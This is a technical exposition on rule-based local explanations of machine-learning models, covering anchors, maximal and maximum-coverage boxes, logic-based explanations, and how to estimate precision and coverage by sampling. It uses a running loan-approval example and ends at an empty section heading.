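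Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make a more abstract argument in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They imagine someone who knows only that the model belongs to a certain set of functions, such as all decision trees. The prediction at the query point rules out every function that gives a different prediction there, and the explanation then rules out every function for which it would be false. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set of functions is strictly less flexible than the set before the explanation.

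They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well a set of functions can fit random noise. Draw n random inputs and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Then find the function in the set, with outputs between −1 and 1, that best matches the labels, and average the products of output and label. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of this score over many draws:

R_n(F) = E[ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

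Here F is the set of functions and σᵢ is the random label of input xᵢ. A set that can match any labels scores 1, and a set with only one function scores 0.

Günther and colleagues prove three results about anchors:

- **Imperfect anchors, trees of any depth:** the anchor is uninformative, even with a precision of 0.999. Take box C, 100 random applicants inside it, and any answers at all for them. A deep enough tree can put a tiny leaf around each applicant who needs the answer "approve", then add approvals elsewhere until they fill exactly 15% of the box. This tree fits the random answers, yet box C has the same precision for it as for the bank's model.
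- **Imperfect anchors, trees of limited depth:** the anchor is informative if n is large enough. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves. If it needs all of them to fit random labels in one small part of the box, it has none left to adjust the rest, and the precision comes out wrong.
- **Perfect anchors with positive coverage, trees of any depth:** the anchor is informative for every n. If all the random inputs fall in the box and all the coins demand the opposite answer, no tree for which the anchor is true can match them.

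A perfect anchor lowers the complexity by half its coverage. With a uniform distribution, a random input has a 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 chance of landing in box A with the label for "approve". For those inputs, the best a tree can do is output a number just on the refusal side of zero, which adds almost nothing to the score. It can match the label everywhere else, so box A lowers the complexity from 1 to 0.7.

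### How far the argument goes

The result for imperfect anchors depends on choosing the tree after drawing the inputs, so that its exceptions fall exactly on the sampled applicants. In practice, the bank's model exists before the next applicant arrives. If box C has a precision of 0.85 for that model, a random applicant from the box has an 85% chance of refusal, however complex the model is. An imperfect anchor shows how common exceptions are but not where they lie. Günther and colleagues regard informativeness as necessary for a good explanation, which seems too strong a requirement for someone who only wants to predict random cases. When the base rate is 0.50, a rule with a precision of 0.95 helps that person greatly, even though it is formally uninformative.

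Where the exceptions fall matters much more to an auditor. If 10,000 applicants fall in a region with a precision of 0.95, the model gives 500 of them a different answer, and all 500 could belong to one minority. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current explanation methods of this kind are fit for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses, unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple. Their argument is strongest for auditing, because an auditor should not assume the exceptions are scattered at random.

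Few models are as flexible as a tree of unlimited depth, but limiting the depth may help less than it seems to. The proof for depth-limited trees uses a sample large enough to put at least one point in every leaf, and a tree of depth 30 can have a billion leaves.

Perfect anchors also meet the definition easily, because any reduction in complexity counts, however small. The car-loan applicant's box covers about 0.006% of the input space, so even if it is pure, it would lower the complexity only from 1 to about 0.99997. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure the amount of information. They also say that perfect anchors are informative for any set of functions, which is more than they prove. For example, box A adds no information if every function in the set already refuses everyone in the box.

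Anyone who relies on these results also needs to know that the precision is exactly 1. Sampling a black box cannot establish this, because a thousand sampled outputs would often all agree even if the precision were 0.9999.

There are good reasons to accept a threshold below 1. *Nothing Else Matters* looks for the shortest rule whose precision is at least 1 − ε, because a longer rule takes more effort to read and covers less. Requiring purity can also let a trivial exception determine the whole explanation. Suppose the bank's model approved a tiny square of applicants inside box A, with x₁ from 3 to 3.1 and x₂ from 6 to 6.1. Box A's precision would fall only to 0.9998, but the highest coverage of any pure box around (2, 2) would fall from 0.60 to 0.40. Most readers would prefer box A. A threshold just below 1 suits people who want a general description of the model, but purity is better for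 people who will act on the answer for one particular case.

### Conflicting anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues expected few conflicts between anchors with different predictions, because each anchor has high precision with high probability and they select the set of anchors to show with a procedure that favours little overlap.

*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala et al.) counts the conflicts by generating anchors for every case in each validation set. For each pair of anchors with different predictions, it uses a logic solver to check whether any possible input could satisfy both.

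| Model | Income | Reoffending | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 4.03% | 0.31% | 2.47% |
| Random forest | 3.27% | 0.25% | 1.18% |
| Logistic regression | 7.86% | 7.81% | 9.38% |
| Neural network | 3.61% | 0.52% | 1.07% |

The table gives the share of these pairs that conflicted. The neural network for income had 597 anchors and 3,212 conflicting pairs. Siala and his co-authors observe that better models tended to have fewer conflicts, and suggest that the quality of anchors depends on the quality of the model. The loan data fit this pattern poorly, since all four models classified about 83% to 84% of test cases correctly, yet the logistic regression's conflict rate was almost nine times the neural network's.

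These figures do not show how often a real applicant would encounter a conflict, because the solver counts a pair as conflicting even if the only inputs that satisfy both anchors are combinations that never occur. The study also compared all the anchors, so it did not test whether the selection procedure avoids conflicts.

High precision limits how much two conflicting anchors can overlap. At every input they share, the model's output differs from the prediction of at least one of them. If both have a precision of at least 0.95 under the same distribution, the overlap therefore cannot exceed 5% of the sum of their coverages. For two anchors that each cover 10% of applicants, that is at most 1% of applicants. But hundreds of anchors form tens of thousands of pairs, so an applicant may still be fairly likely to fall under some conflicting pair.

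Rules with no exceptions in a sample can still conflict on cases outside it. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) studies explanations that list some of a case's feature values and have no counterexample in a given dataset. Suppose the bank's model sees only whether income and savings are high or low, and approves only when both are high. The dataset contains one applicant with both low, whom the bank refuses, and one with both high, whom it approves. "Low savings means refusal" and "high income means approval" both have a precision of 1 on this dataset, but they give opposite predictions for an applicant with high income and low savings.

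Amgoud and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can always return an explanation, avoid all conflicts and leave out every condition the dataset does not require, all at once. Explanations that hold over the whole feature space never conflict, but checking them is computationally hard. A method that works from a sample can avoid conflicts by keeping extra conditions, such as high savings as well as high income in the second rule.

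If a conflict occurs, Ribeiro and colleagues would alert the user, suggest further investigation and perhaps raise the precision threshold. A threshold of 0.99 would cut the largest possible overlap from 5% to 1% of the combined coverage, and only a precision of 1 would eliminate it.

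## Maximality, or whether the region could have been larger

A pure box is maximal if any extension along a single feature would make it impure. Extending a box means moving one end of a numeric feature's interval outwards or allowing one more value of a categorical feature. Dandl and colleagues define a box B as maximal if it meets two conditions:

- For every numeric feature j, with interval [l_j, u_j], no value x_j < l_j gives prec(B ∪ [x_j, l_j]) = 1, and no value x_j > u_j gives prec(B ∪ [u_j, x_j]) = 1.
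- For every categorical feature j, with allowed values B_j, no value x_j outside B_j gives prec(B ∪ x_j) = 1.

Here B ∪ [x_j, l_j] is the box that results from stretching feature j's interval down to x_j and leaving every other feature alone.

Purity has to be a separate requirement because impure boxes automatically meet both conditions. Box C, where x₁ ranges from 0 to 8, already contains approved applicants. Extending the box can't remove them, so no extension has a precision of 1.

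To check whether a pure box B is maximal, it is enough to try widening it one feature at a time. If a larger pure box contains B, it is wider than B in at least one feature. Widening B to match it in that feature alone gives a box that still fits inside the larger one, so it is pure too. Therefore, if B cannot be widened in any single feature and stay pure, no larger pure box contains it.

### Maximal and maximum-coverage boxes

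Boxes A and B are both maximal. The only way to extend box A is to let x₁ exceed 6, which brings in approved applicants with x₂ above 4. The only way to extend box B is to let x₂ exceed 4, which brings in approved applicants with x₁ above 6. Under a uniform distribution, only box A has maximum coverage. If 70% of applicants have x₂ below 4, only box B does, but both boxes are still maximal.

A maximal box can be much smaller than the best one. Suppose the bank approved applicants only when x₁ was above 9 and x₂ was above 2. The two boxes would then cover 0.90 and 0.20, and both would be maximal.

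The order in which a search extends the features can affect which maximal box it finds. A search might start at the point (2, 2). If it extends x₁ first, x₁ can take its full range, because the model refuses everyone when x₂ is 2. It can then extend x₂ only up to 4, which gives box B. If the search extends x₂ first, x₂ takes its full range and x₁ can then only go up to 6, which gives box A. Extending both upper limits at the same speed also gives box A, because x₂ is already past 4 when x₁ reaches 6.

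A search that only extends its box can't get from box B to box A. It would have to cut x₁ back from 10 to 6, which lowers coverage, before it could raise x₂. Havasi and colleagues note that their greedy baseline gets stuck this way.

### What a box reveals about features

Maximality helps readers interpret the ranges in a box. Dandl and colleagues prove that a maximal box spans the full range of any feature that the model ignores (their Theorem 1). Suppose the bank's model ignores age, but a maximal box allows only ages 20 to 30. Any 50-year-old who meets the rest of the rule would be in the box if their age were 25, and the model refuses everyone in the box. Because the model ignores age, it also refuses the 50-year-old. The box could therefore have included age 50, so it was not maximal.

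They also prove that a pure box cannot span the full range of a locally relevant feature (Theorem 2). A feature is locally relevant if some change to it alone moves the query point's output outside the target range. A box that contained the query point and spanned the feature's full range would also contain this changed input, so it would not be pure. On a continuous scale, a single point has zero probability and does not affect precision, so strictly the changed input also needs neighbours whose outputs fall outside the target range and which together have positive probability.

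The query point (2, 9) illustrates Theorem 2. Raising x₁ to 8 would turn this refusal into an approval, so every pure box around the point must limit x₁. Box A, the only maximal box that contains the point, does limit x₁.

The converses of both theorems are false. Box A spans the full range of x₂, but the model uses x₂, so a full range does not prove that the model ignores a feature. Box A also limits x₁, which is not locally relevant at (2, 2) because the model refuses everyone with x₂ = 2. A limited range therefore does not prove that changing the feature alone would change the answer.

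By Theorem 2, readers of a pure box can take a full range to mean that the feature has no local effect. Theorem 1 lets readers of a maximal box conclude that the model uses every feature the box limits. The car-loan applicant's box limits her age, job, housing, checking account, credit amount and duration. If the box is maximal, the model uses all six, even though changing only her age, job or housing would not have altered the prediction. If it is not maximal, the search may have stopped too early, and the box may require "rent" even though the model ignores housing. Similarly, an auditor who finds a box with no men in it can conclude from the box that the model uses sex only if the box is maximal.

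Theorem 1 can fail if the reference distribution leaves parts of the input space empty. Suppose again that the model ignores age, and that some older applicants have both x₁ above 6 and x₂ above 4 but no applicant under 30 does. The rule "under 30", which puts no limits on either score, has a precision of 1 for refusals, and extending it to older ages would bring in approved applicants. The box is therefore maximal, even though it limits a feature that the model ignores. The proof fails because changing an older applicant's age to 25 can create a person who never occurs in the data. The theorem holds if "pure" means that every possible input in the box gets the same answer.

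### When a maximum-coverage box is not maximal

Dandl and colleagues state that a box with maximum coverage is always maximal. The argument is that if a pure box could grow and stay pure, the larger box would cover more, so the original could not have had the maximum coverage. But the larger box covers more only if the added part has positive probability.

Suppose no applicant has x₁ between 5 and 6, and the rest are spread evenly over the square. Box A and a narrower box that stops at x₁ = 5 then both cover 56% of applicants, more than box B does. Both are maximum-coverage boxes, but the narrower one is not maximal.

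Finite data always have such gaps, so many boxes of different sizes contain exactly the same data points. A search that only counts points scores them all equally and may not return the widest. After their search, Havasi and colleagues therefore push each side outwards until it reaches a sampled input with the wrong answer or the end of the feature's range, starting with the side that adds the most volume. Expanding the sides in a random order gave boxes that were only slightly smaller.

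Growing a box into empty space can also make its rule wrong there. Suppose some applicants have x₁ between 6 and 7, but all of them have x₂ at or below 4. Box A can then grow to x₁ = 7 and keep a precision of 1. The larger box is maximal under this distribution, but its rule is wrong for (6.5, 9), which the model would approve. A uniform distribution avoids both problems because it gives positive probability to every part of the space with positive volume.

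### Related ideas in logic-based explanation

Researchers in logic-based explanation analyze the model's formula instead of sampling its outputs. Their basic concept is the abductive explanation, a set of the query point's feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. Removing any value from the set would lose the guarantee. The point (2, 2) has two such explanations, "x₁ is 2" and "x₂ is 2". Each is as short as possible but covers only a line through the square.

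In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) widen these values into ranges. Their method starts from an abductive explanation and takes its features one at a time, in some order, adding as many values of each as it can while the guarantee holds. The resulting box is maximal, apart from small gaps due to step size, because a value that broke the guarantee earlier still breaks it after the other ranges have widened. Widening "x₁ is 2" gives box A, and widening "x₂ is 2" gives box B.

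In their main example, a student's final score is the larger of the project mark and a weighted sum of 30% quiz, 60% exam and 10% homework. All marks run from 0 to 10, and a score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project gets a B, and the abductive explanation is "quiz 5 and project 8". The inflated version is "quiz from 0 to 6.6 and project from 7 to 8.8". Under the formula, the upper limits could be just under 6.67 for the quiz and just under 9 for the project. The reported limits are lower because the method widens the ranges in fixed steps.

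Another example from Izza and colleagues shows how a rule can be correct without being maximal. A model predicts accident risk for drivers who are not in the "adult" age group and whose car is red, blue, green or black. For a young driver with a red car, they give the rule "young or senior, with a red, blue or green car". The rule would still be correct if it included black.

*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) replaces the fixed steps with an optimisation problem. To find a feature's upper limit, its Onestep method computes the lowest value above the query point's at which the prediction can change, and sets the limit just below it. A feature extended early can still leave little room for the rest, so the Twostep method first extends each feature only part of the way, then goes through them all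 again and extends each as far as it can.

The bank that refuses everyone whose two scores add up to 10 or less illustrates the difference. Starting from (2, 2), Onestep extends x₁ to 8, after which x₂ cannot rise above 2, so its box covers 16% of the square. Twostep extends each limit only halfway at first and ends with limits of 6.5 and 3.5, so its box covers about 23%. The largest pure box covers 25%. All three boxes are maximal, apart from the small margin that the optimisation leaves at each limit.

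Rocha Filho and colleagues compared the methods on 12 datasets, using linear classifiers and small neural networks. For neural networks trained on glass samples, the average explanation covered 2.52 data points with Twostep and 1.46 with Onestep. For linear classifiers trained on banknotes, the averages were 51 and 36. On the five datasets with 13 or more features, the averages hardly differed between the methods, and most explanations covered little more than the query point itself. In 303 cases from a dataset on students' knowledge, Twostep covered more points than Onestep in 60 and fewer in 89. It also took longer, up to about 5 seconds per explanation instead of 2. Since both methods return essentially maximal boxes, these differences show how much coverage can vary among such boxes.

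Twostep would make no difference in the running example. Each abductive explanation of (2, 2) contains one feature, so the choice between boxes A and B is made before either method starts widening ranges.

Cooper and Amgoud (2022), in *Coverage-based explanations for classifiers*, compare rules by the inputs they cover, considering only inputs that can occur given known constraints between features. A coverage-based prime implicant is a rule that guarantees the prediction, where no other rule that guarantees it covers all the same inputs and more. It is therefore maximal among rules that fix some feature values and leave the others free.

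In one example, a university admits a student with a computer science degree, an exam mark of 65, and courses in programming and algorithms. The decision has two possible abductive explanations. One lists the degree and the mark, and the other lists the mark and both courses. Every computer science graduate has taken both courses, so the longer rule covers everyone the shorter one does, as well as some graduates in other subjects. Only the longer rule is a coverage-based prime implicant.

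Comparing coverage can also remove many redundant rules. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) describes a model that uses a single feature, whose value is 1 exactly when at least half of the other features are 1. With 21 features, if all of them are 1, any ten of the other twenty guarantee the answer. This gives 184,756 abductive explanations, plus one that names only the feature the model uses. Only the single-feature explanation is a coverage-based prime implicant. Some rules can still cover exactly the same possible inputs, as the two boxes on either side of an empty gap did. Cooper and Amgoud treat such rules as equivalent, and their "preferred" version keeps one from each group.

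| Notion | What it makes smallest or largest | Result for (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanation | Smallest set of fixed features, in that none can be dropped | x₁ = 2, or x₂ = 2 |
| Inflated explanation | Largest set of values for each feature in turn | Box A or box B |
| Coverage-based prime implicant | Largest set of possible inputs, among rules that fix values | x₁ = 2, or x₂ = 2 |
| Maximal box | Largest box, in that no larger pure box contains it | Box A or box B |
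| Maximum-coverage box | Highest probability | Box A under a uniform distribution |

### The cost of finding the largest box

A program can find a maximal box in a finite dataset with little computation by starting at the query point and pushing out each side in turn until it meets a point with a different answer. Finding the box with the most points is much harder. *The Maximum Box Problem and its Application to Data Analysis* shows that this problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of features but is NP-complete in general.

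Finding the largest box is hard because the number of candidate boxes grows exponentially with the number of features. The sides of the box only need to line up with data points, so 100 points allow at most 10,000 intervals per feature. That makes up to 10⁸ boxes with two features and 10⁴⁰ with ten. Better algorithms avoid checking them all, but none can run in polynomial time in every case unless P = NP.

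Dandl and colleagues note that the problem stays hard when the box must contain a query point. If that version were easy, the original problem would be too, because it could be solved by running that version once for each positive point and keeping the best result.

Havasi and colleagues prove a different kind of limit, on the number of model calls, that would hold even if P = NP. Their proof is written for stand-in models but applies equally to refusals. For example, a bank might score applicants from 0 to 1 on ten features, count a score as high if it is at least r, and refuse everyone with at most four high scores. If the query point has no high scores, the largest pure box leaves four features free and keeps the other six below r, so its volume is r⁶.

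Now suppose the model may have one hidden exception, in which it also refuses applicants who score high on five particular features and no others. A pure box can then leave those five features free, which gives a volume of r⁵. If r is 0.1, someone who misses the exception ends up with a box ten times too small, and this factor grows without limit as r approaches zero.

The exception is hard to find because each model call rules out at most one possibility. The model's answer for an applicant with four or fewer high scores, or with six or more, is the same whether or not there is an exception. A call for an applicant with exactly five high scores tests only that set of five. There are "10 choose 5" = 252 such sets, so finding the exception takes about 126 calls on average if every set is equally likely. For D features, the number of sets is "D choose D/2", which is 184,756 for 20 features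 and about 155 million for 30.

This result leaves a good deal possible:

- **Finding a maximal box:** the ten-feature bank's box leaves four features free, and an exception could extend it only by freeing one of the other six. Someone who knows how the bank's model is built can therefore check whether the box is maximal with six calls. For a black box about which nothing is known, no finite number of calls can prove that a box on continuous features is maximal, or even pure.
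- **Models with more structure:** the proof needs an exception that depends on half the features at once. Havasi and colleagues also tested their search on an artificial function with 30 features, half of which had no effect. The largest pure box had a volume of 10^22.2, and their search found boxes averaging between 10^22.0 and 10^23.9. Some were larger than the pure optimum because the search required a purity of only 99%. It used 0.6 to 1.1 million calls, while the worst case needs about 78 million on average.
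- **Reading the model directly:** the limit applies only to people who can't see inside the model. Someone with the formula could simply look up the exception. However, Cooper and Amgoud (2022) report that even with a known model, checking whether an abductive explanation has maximum coverage is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

Havasi and colleagues expect the problem to be similar or worse when the required precision is below 1, but they prove the limit only for pure boxes.

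Their search saves time by fixing the limits for small groups of features and staying within those limits as it adds more features, so it can miss the best box. Suppose the bank adds a third score, x₃, and approves applicants when x₂ is above 4 and either x₁ is above 6 or x₃ is above 1. For a query point with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 2 and x₃ = 0.5, box A is the best choice when the search considers only x₁ and x₂. With all three features, the best box keeps x₂ at or below 4, leaves the others free and covers 0.40. A search that keeps the earlier limit of 6 on x₁ can cover only 0.24, and its box isn't even maximal. Havasi and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to find the largest box for models like this.

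### What a yes-or-no measure leaves out

Under Dandl and colleagues' definition, a box is either maximal or not. A box with x₁ from 0 to 5.99 and x₂ free covers 0.599 of the square but fails the test, while box B covers 0.40 and passes. A tiny square around (2, 2) also fails, so the test does not distinguish it from the first box. Boxes that narrowly fail are probably common in practice, since no method in their benchmark produced maximal boxes in more than 60% of cases.

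A graded measure could record how far each side can still move before the box becomes impure, as a share of the feature's range. The upper limit of x₁ could move by 0.001 of its range for the box that stops at 5.99, and by 0.79 for a square from 1.9 to 2.1. Separate figures for each feature would also preserve the most useful part of Theorem 1, whose proof works for one feature at a time. Suppose the car-loan applicant's box could grow to include slightly larger loans but no type of housing other than renting. The box would fail the yes-or-no test, but she could still conclude that the model uses housing, provided that every input in the box really gets the same answer.

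The spare room on each side of a box does not show whether a different box would cover more. Box B has no spare room, yet box A covers 50% more. Dividing a box's coverage by that of the maximum-coverage box would measure this shortfall, giving box B a score of 0.67. However, this requires finding the maximum-coverage box first.

It takes much less computation to find an upper limit on the largest pure box's coverage than to find the box itself. Every pure box around a query point lies within the point's single-feature ranges, so it can't cover more than the box those ranges form together. For the car-loan applicant, that outer box covers about 13% of the input space, and her own box covers roughly a two-thousandth of that. The limit can be far too high, though. In the running example it is the whole square, but no pure box around (2, 2) has coverage above 0.60.

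## Estimating the measures from training data and sampled data

For a real black box, nobody can work out coverage and precision from a formula, as the running example allows. Except for models small enough to count exactly, researchers estimate both by taking n evaluation inputs x₁, …, xₙ, querying the model on them and counting:

- estimated coverage = (1/n) Σ 1(xᵢ ∈ B)
- estimated precision = Σ 1(xᵢ ∈ B and f(xᵢ) ∈ Y′) / Σ 1(xᵢ ∈ B)

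The coverage estimate uses all n inputs, but the precision estimate uses only those inside the box. A small box can therefore have a decent coverage estimate but a very poor precision estimate, or no precision estimate if no input falls inside.

### Testing maximality with finite data

Dandl and colleagues apply their definition of maximality to the evaluation data instead of the whole input space. One way to do this is to check, for each side of the box, the points beyond it that meet all the rule's other conditions, since moving that side can add only these points. If the nearest one has an output in the target range, the box can grow to include it and stay pure, so the box is not maximal. If its output is outside the range, the box cannot grow on that side and stay pure. For a categorical feature, the tester adds one excluded value at a time and checks the outputs of the points this brings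 into the box.

The test result depends heavily on which points lie just outside the box. Box A is maximal, but under a uniform distribution it fails this test 40% of the time. Just beyond x₁ = 6, the model approves the 60% of inputs with x₂ above 4 and refuses the other 40%. If the nearest evaluation point is (6.01, 3), a refusal, the box can grow to include it and so fails the test. More data does not lower the failure rate, because the nearest point is equally likely to be a refusal however close it is to the box. Box B fails 60% of the time for the same reason.

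More data helps catch boxes that are slightly too small. A box that stops at x₁ = 5.99 leaves out a strip containing 0.1% of the inputs. With 1,000 evaluation points, none fall in the strip about 37% of the time, and the box wrongly passes in about 22% of tests. With 100,000 points, it almost never passes.

The evaluator also has to decide how to treat a side of the box with no points beyond it. Under a literal reading of the definition, a box that could grow into empty space is not maximal, since adding no points leaves the precision at 1. Ignoring such growth makes the test easy to pass where data are scarce. Maximality rates therefore depend a good deal on the evaluation data as well as the method. The boxes from MaxBox passed 60% of the time on training data and 6% on uniform samples.

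A steadier test would move each side by a minimum distance and sample many points in the added strip. Dandl and colleagues use this idea to repair boxes after a search. They first remove parts of the box where new samples have outputs outside the target range. They then try to widen the box along each numeric feature by 10% of that feature's range, and accept a strip only if 100 new samples in it all have outputs in the target range. If no strip qualifies, they try smaller steps, down to a set minimum. For box A, 60% of the strip from 6 to 7 is approvals, so 100 samples from it would practically never all be refusals.

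### Real inputs or uniform samples

Training data are real inputs, so the share of them inside a box estimates the share of real cases the rule applies to. But they are often sparse around the query point. The six datasets in Dandl and colleagues' benchmark have between 315 and 1,473 rows, and on average only 184 rows lay in the part of the input space where a pure box around the query point could be. That may be too few to detect that a box includes areas where the model's prediction differs, or that it stops well short of where the prediction changes.

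The number of uniform samples is limited only by how many times the model can be called. Under a uniform distribution, coverage can be computed without sampling, since it is the box's share of the input space's volume. Precision can be estimated by sampling inside the finished box, drawing each feature's value at random from its interval or set. However, many of these inputs may never occur in practice, so the estimate does not show how reliable the rule is for actual applicants.

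Uniform sampling also becomes inefficient when a search has to find the box first. Havasi and colleagues considered sampling the whole space once and looking for the largest box that contains no wrong answers. With many features, the samples always leave large areas empty, and such a box can wrongly include them. They report that boxes found this way almost always have precision near zero. Their own search therefore adds features gradually and samples again at each stage.

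### The largest local box

Dandl and colleagues narrow the sampling region with what they call the largest local box. They start from the query point and vary one numeric feature along an evenly spaced grid, keeping the others fixed. The limits for that feature are the nearest values on either side at which the output leaves the target range. For a categorical feature, they keep every value that leaves the output in the range. If a user declares a feature unchangeable, it stays at the query point's value.

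The region combines the query point's single-feature ranges, like those in the fourth column of the credit table. It contains every pure box around the query point, because such a box includes the cases where only one feature changes. A coarse grid can make the region too large but never too small. For the query point (2, 9) and a grid in steps of 1, the first approval comes at x₁ = 7, so the region runs from x₁ = 0 to x₁ = 7 and is slightly larger than box A, which it contains. For (2, 2), the region is the whole square, so using it saves no work.

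Once they have this local box, Dandl and colleagues drop all training rows outside it and, in some of their tests, sample new inputs uniformly inside it. Coverage measured on these samples is a share of the local box, so it must be multiplied by the box's share of the whole space to give coverage of the whole space.

The largest local box can be far too big to sample from when estimating precision. The car-loan applicant's final box fills only about 1/2,000 of her largest local box. Of 1,000 uniform samples from the local box, the number Dandl and colleagues used for evaluation, an average of about 0.5 would land in her final box. Sampling directly inside the final box avoids this problem.

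### How Anchors alters inputs

Ribeiro and colleagues sample tabular data for Anchors by fixing the features named in the rule and taking all the other values from one row of a validation dataset. The samples are neither unchanged real rows nor uniform draws. If the rule fixes age at 22 and housing at "rent", the other seven values might come from a 60-year-old homeowner. Those values fit together because they belong to one real person, but they may not fit a 22-year-old renter.

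This matters if the features are correlated. Suppose again that none of the bank's applicants has both x₁ above 6 and x₂ above 4, and consider the rule "x₁ above 6" for a refused applicant at (8, 2). Every real applicant who meets this rule is refused, so its precision on real rows is 1. But Anchors might take x₂ from an applicant at (2, 9) and create (8, 9), which the model approves, so the estimated precision falls below 1. *MAnchors* writes the sampling distribution as the ordinary distribution of inputs given that they satisfy the rule, but mixing rows produces that distribution only if the fixed features are independent of the others.

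An anchor's coverage can therefore come from real validation rows and its precision from mixed rows, which have a different distribution, so multiplying the two does not necessarily give the share of real applicants to whom the rule applies correctly. Dandl and colleagues say the version in their benchmark permutes the data column by column, which would also break the links among the free features.

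For text, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the words in the rule and replace other words with random ones of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. The new sentences therefore have the same length and usually make sense. For example, if the rule fixes "not" and "bad" in "This movie is not bad", "movie" might become another noun. The standard code that Lopardo and colleagues analysed replaces words with placeholders instead, so the same rule could have a different precision with that code.

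### How much a few agreeing points can establish

The diabetes dataset in Dandl and colleagues' benchmark has 768 rows, so a box with a coverage of 0.02 would contain about 15 of them. If the model makes the same prediction for all 15 as for the query point, the estimated precision is 1, but the 95% lower bound is about 0.82, because 15 independent inputs would all get that prediction 5% of the time if the true precision were 0.82 (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). If one of the 15 got a different prediction, the estimate would be 0.93 and the lower bound about 0.72. The coverage estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.03.

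| Inputs in the box, all agreeing | Lower bound, 95% confidence | Lower bound, 99% confidence | Rows needed if coverage is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 750 |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.925 | 2,950 |
| 299 | 0.99 | 0.985 | 14,950 |
| 459 | 0.993 | 0.99 | 22,950 |

Havasi and colleagues use the same reasoning to decide how many samples to draw. They want to accept a box only if its precision is at least ρ, and to be wrong with a probability of at most δ. If the precision is below ρ, the chance that M samples all agree is below ρᴹ. Setting ρᴹ ≤ δ and solving for M gives

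M = ⌈log δ / log ρ⌉

With ρ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this is 4.605 / 0.01005 = 458.2, which rounds up to 459. The box fails if there is even one disagreement.

The test often rejects boxes that should pass. A box with a precision of 0.995 passes only 10% of the time, and one with a precision of 0.999 passes 63% of the time. To pass reliably, a box needs a precision of around 0.9999, which is about what Havasi and colleagues measured for the boxes their method returned.

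One test of 459 samples is not enough if the search keeps testing new boxes until one passes. If it tried 100 boxes that were all just below the required precision, at least one would probably pass by luck. Havasi and colleagues therefore make each test stricter than the one before, with levels δ₁, δ₂, … that add up to δ. By their formula, the first test needs about 510 agreeing samples and the hundredth only about 1,340. They also draw new samples for every test, because the search has already shaped the box to exclude every known wrong answer and the old samples would always agree. If a test finds wrong answers, the search adds them to the known ones and starts again.

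### How Anchors spends its samples

Anchors compares many candidate rules, and drawing hundreds of samples for each would waste most of them on clearly bad rules. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as a multi-armed bandit problem, where the goal is to find the best of several options with unknown average rewards in as few tries as possible. Each candidate rule is an option, and each try runs the model on one altered input that satisfies the rule. The reward is 1 if the model gives the same output as it did for the original input and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is the rule's precision.

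The search for the most precise rule uses an algorithm called KL-LUCB and, in its simplest form, goes like this:

1. Start with a rule that has no conditions, and make one candidate for each condition that the query point satisfies.
2. Keep an upper and a lower confidence limit on each candidate's precision.
3. Take the candidate with the highest estimate and the rival with the highest upper limit, draw one sample for each, and update their limits.
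4. Stop when the rival's upper limit is no more than ε above the leader's lower limit. Ribeiro and colleagues set ε to 0.1.
5. If the precision threshold τ lies between the leader's two limits, keep sampling the leader until it is clearly above or below.
6. If it is above, return the rule. Otherwise, add another condition in every possible way and go back to step 2.

The confidence limits come from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which measures how poorly a true precision q fits an observed share p. After n samples, the limits are the values of q on either side of p at which n × KL(p, q) reaches a set level β. If all the samples agree, p is 1 and the lower limit is e^(−β/n). With β = log(1/δ), this matches the bound in the table above. KL-LUCB uses a somewhat higher β to allow for repeated checks and several candidates.

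*Nothing Else Matters*, the forerunner of the Anchors paper, used Hoeffding bounds instead, which do not narrow as the precision approaches 1. Showing a precision of 0.95 with 95% confidence would take about 600 agreeing samples with a Hoeffding bound, against 59 with the KL bound. Rules near the threshold need many samples even with the KL bound. If 96% of a rule's samples agree, showing that its precision exceeds 0.95 takes about 2,700 samples, even with the lowest β. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest looser settings or a cap on the number of samples for difficult cases, but a rule accepted at the cap would lack the usual guarantee.

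The simple search keeps only one rule at a time, cannot undo a bad choice and ignores coverage. Suppose each of the bank's features has two bins, split at x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 4. For the query point (2, 2), the one-condition candidates are boxes A and B. Both are pure, so the search might return either. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore used a beam search for their published results, which keeps the ten most precise candidates in each round. Among all candidates whose lower limit exceeds τ, it stores the one with the highest coverage, and it drops any longer rule that cannot beat that coverage. In this example, it would keep both boxes and choose box A, which has a coverage of 0.60. The only two-condition rule has a coverage of 0.24, so the search would drop it and end.

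The returned anchor A is guaranteed to satisfy P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, with τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05 in the paper. In each round there is also a 95% probability that the chosen candidates are within 0.1 of the most precise ones available. Neither guarantee means that the anchor has the highest possible coverage, since the beam may have dropped the start of a better rule. Precision is also measured on altered inputs, not real ones. The outlined algorithm uses the same δ in every round, with no correction like that of Havasi and colleagues, so the risk of accepting a bad rule can add up over a long search.

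The choice of δ matters as much as the choice of τ. *MAnchors* reports tests with δ = 0.6, which under the paper's definition guarantees the precision threshold with a probability of only 0.4. Even with this weak guarantee, sampling took most of the running time. An explanation took an average of 0.18 seconds for boosted trees that predict income and 513 seconds for the language model Llama 3 8B, because each sample requires a call to the model.

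### Why the chosen rule looks better than it is

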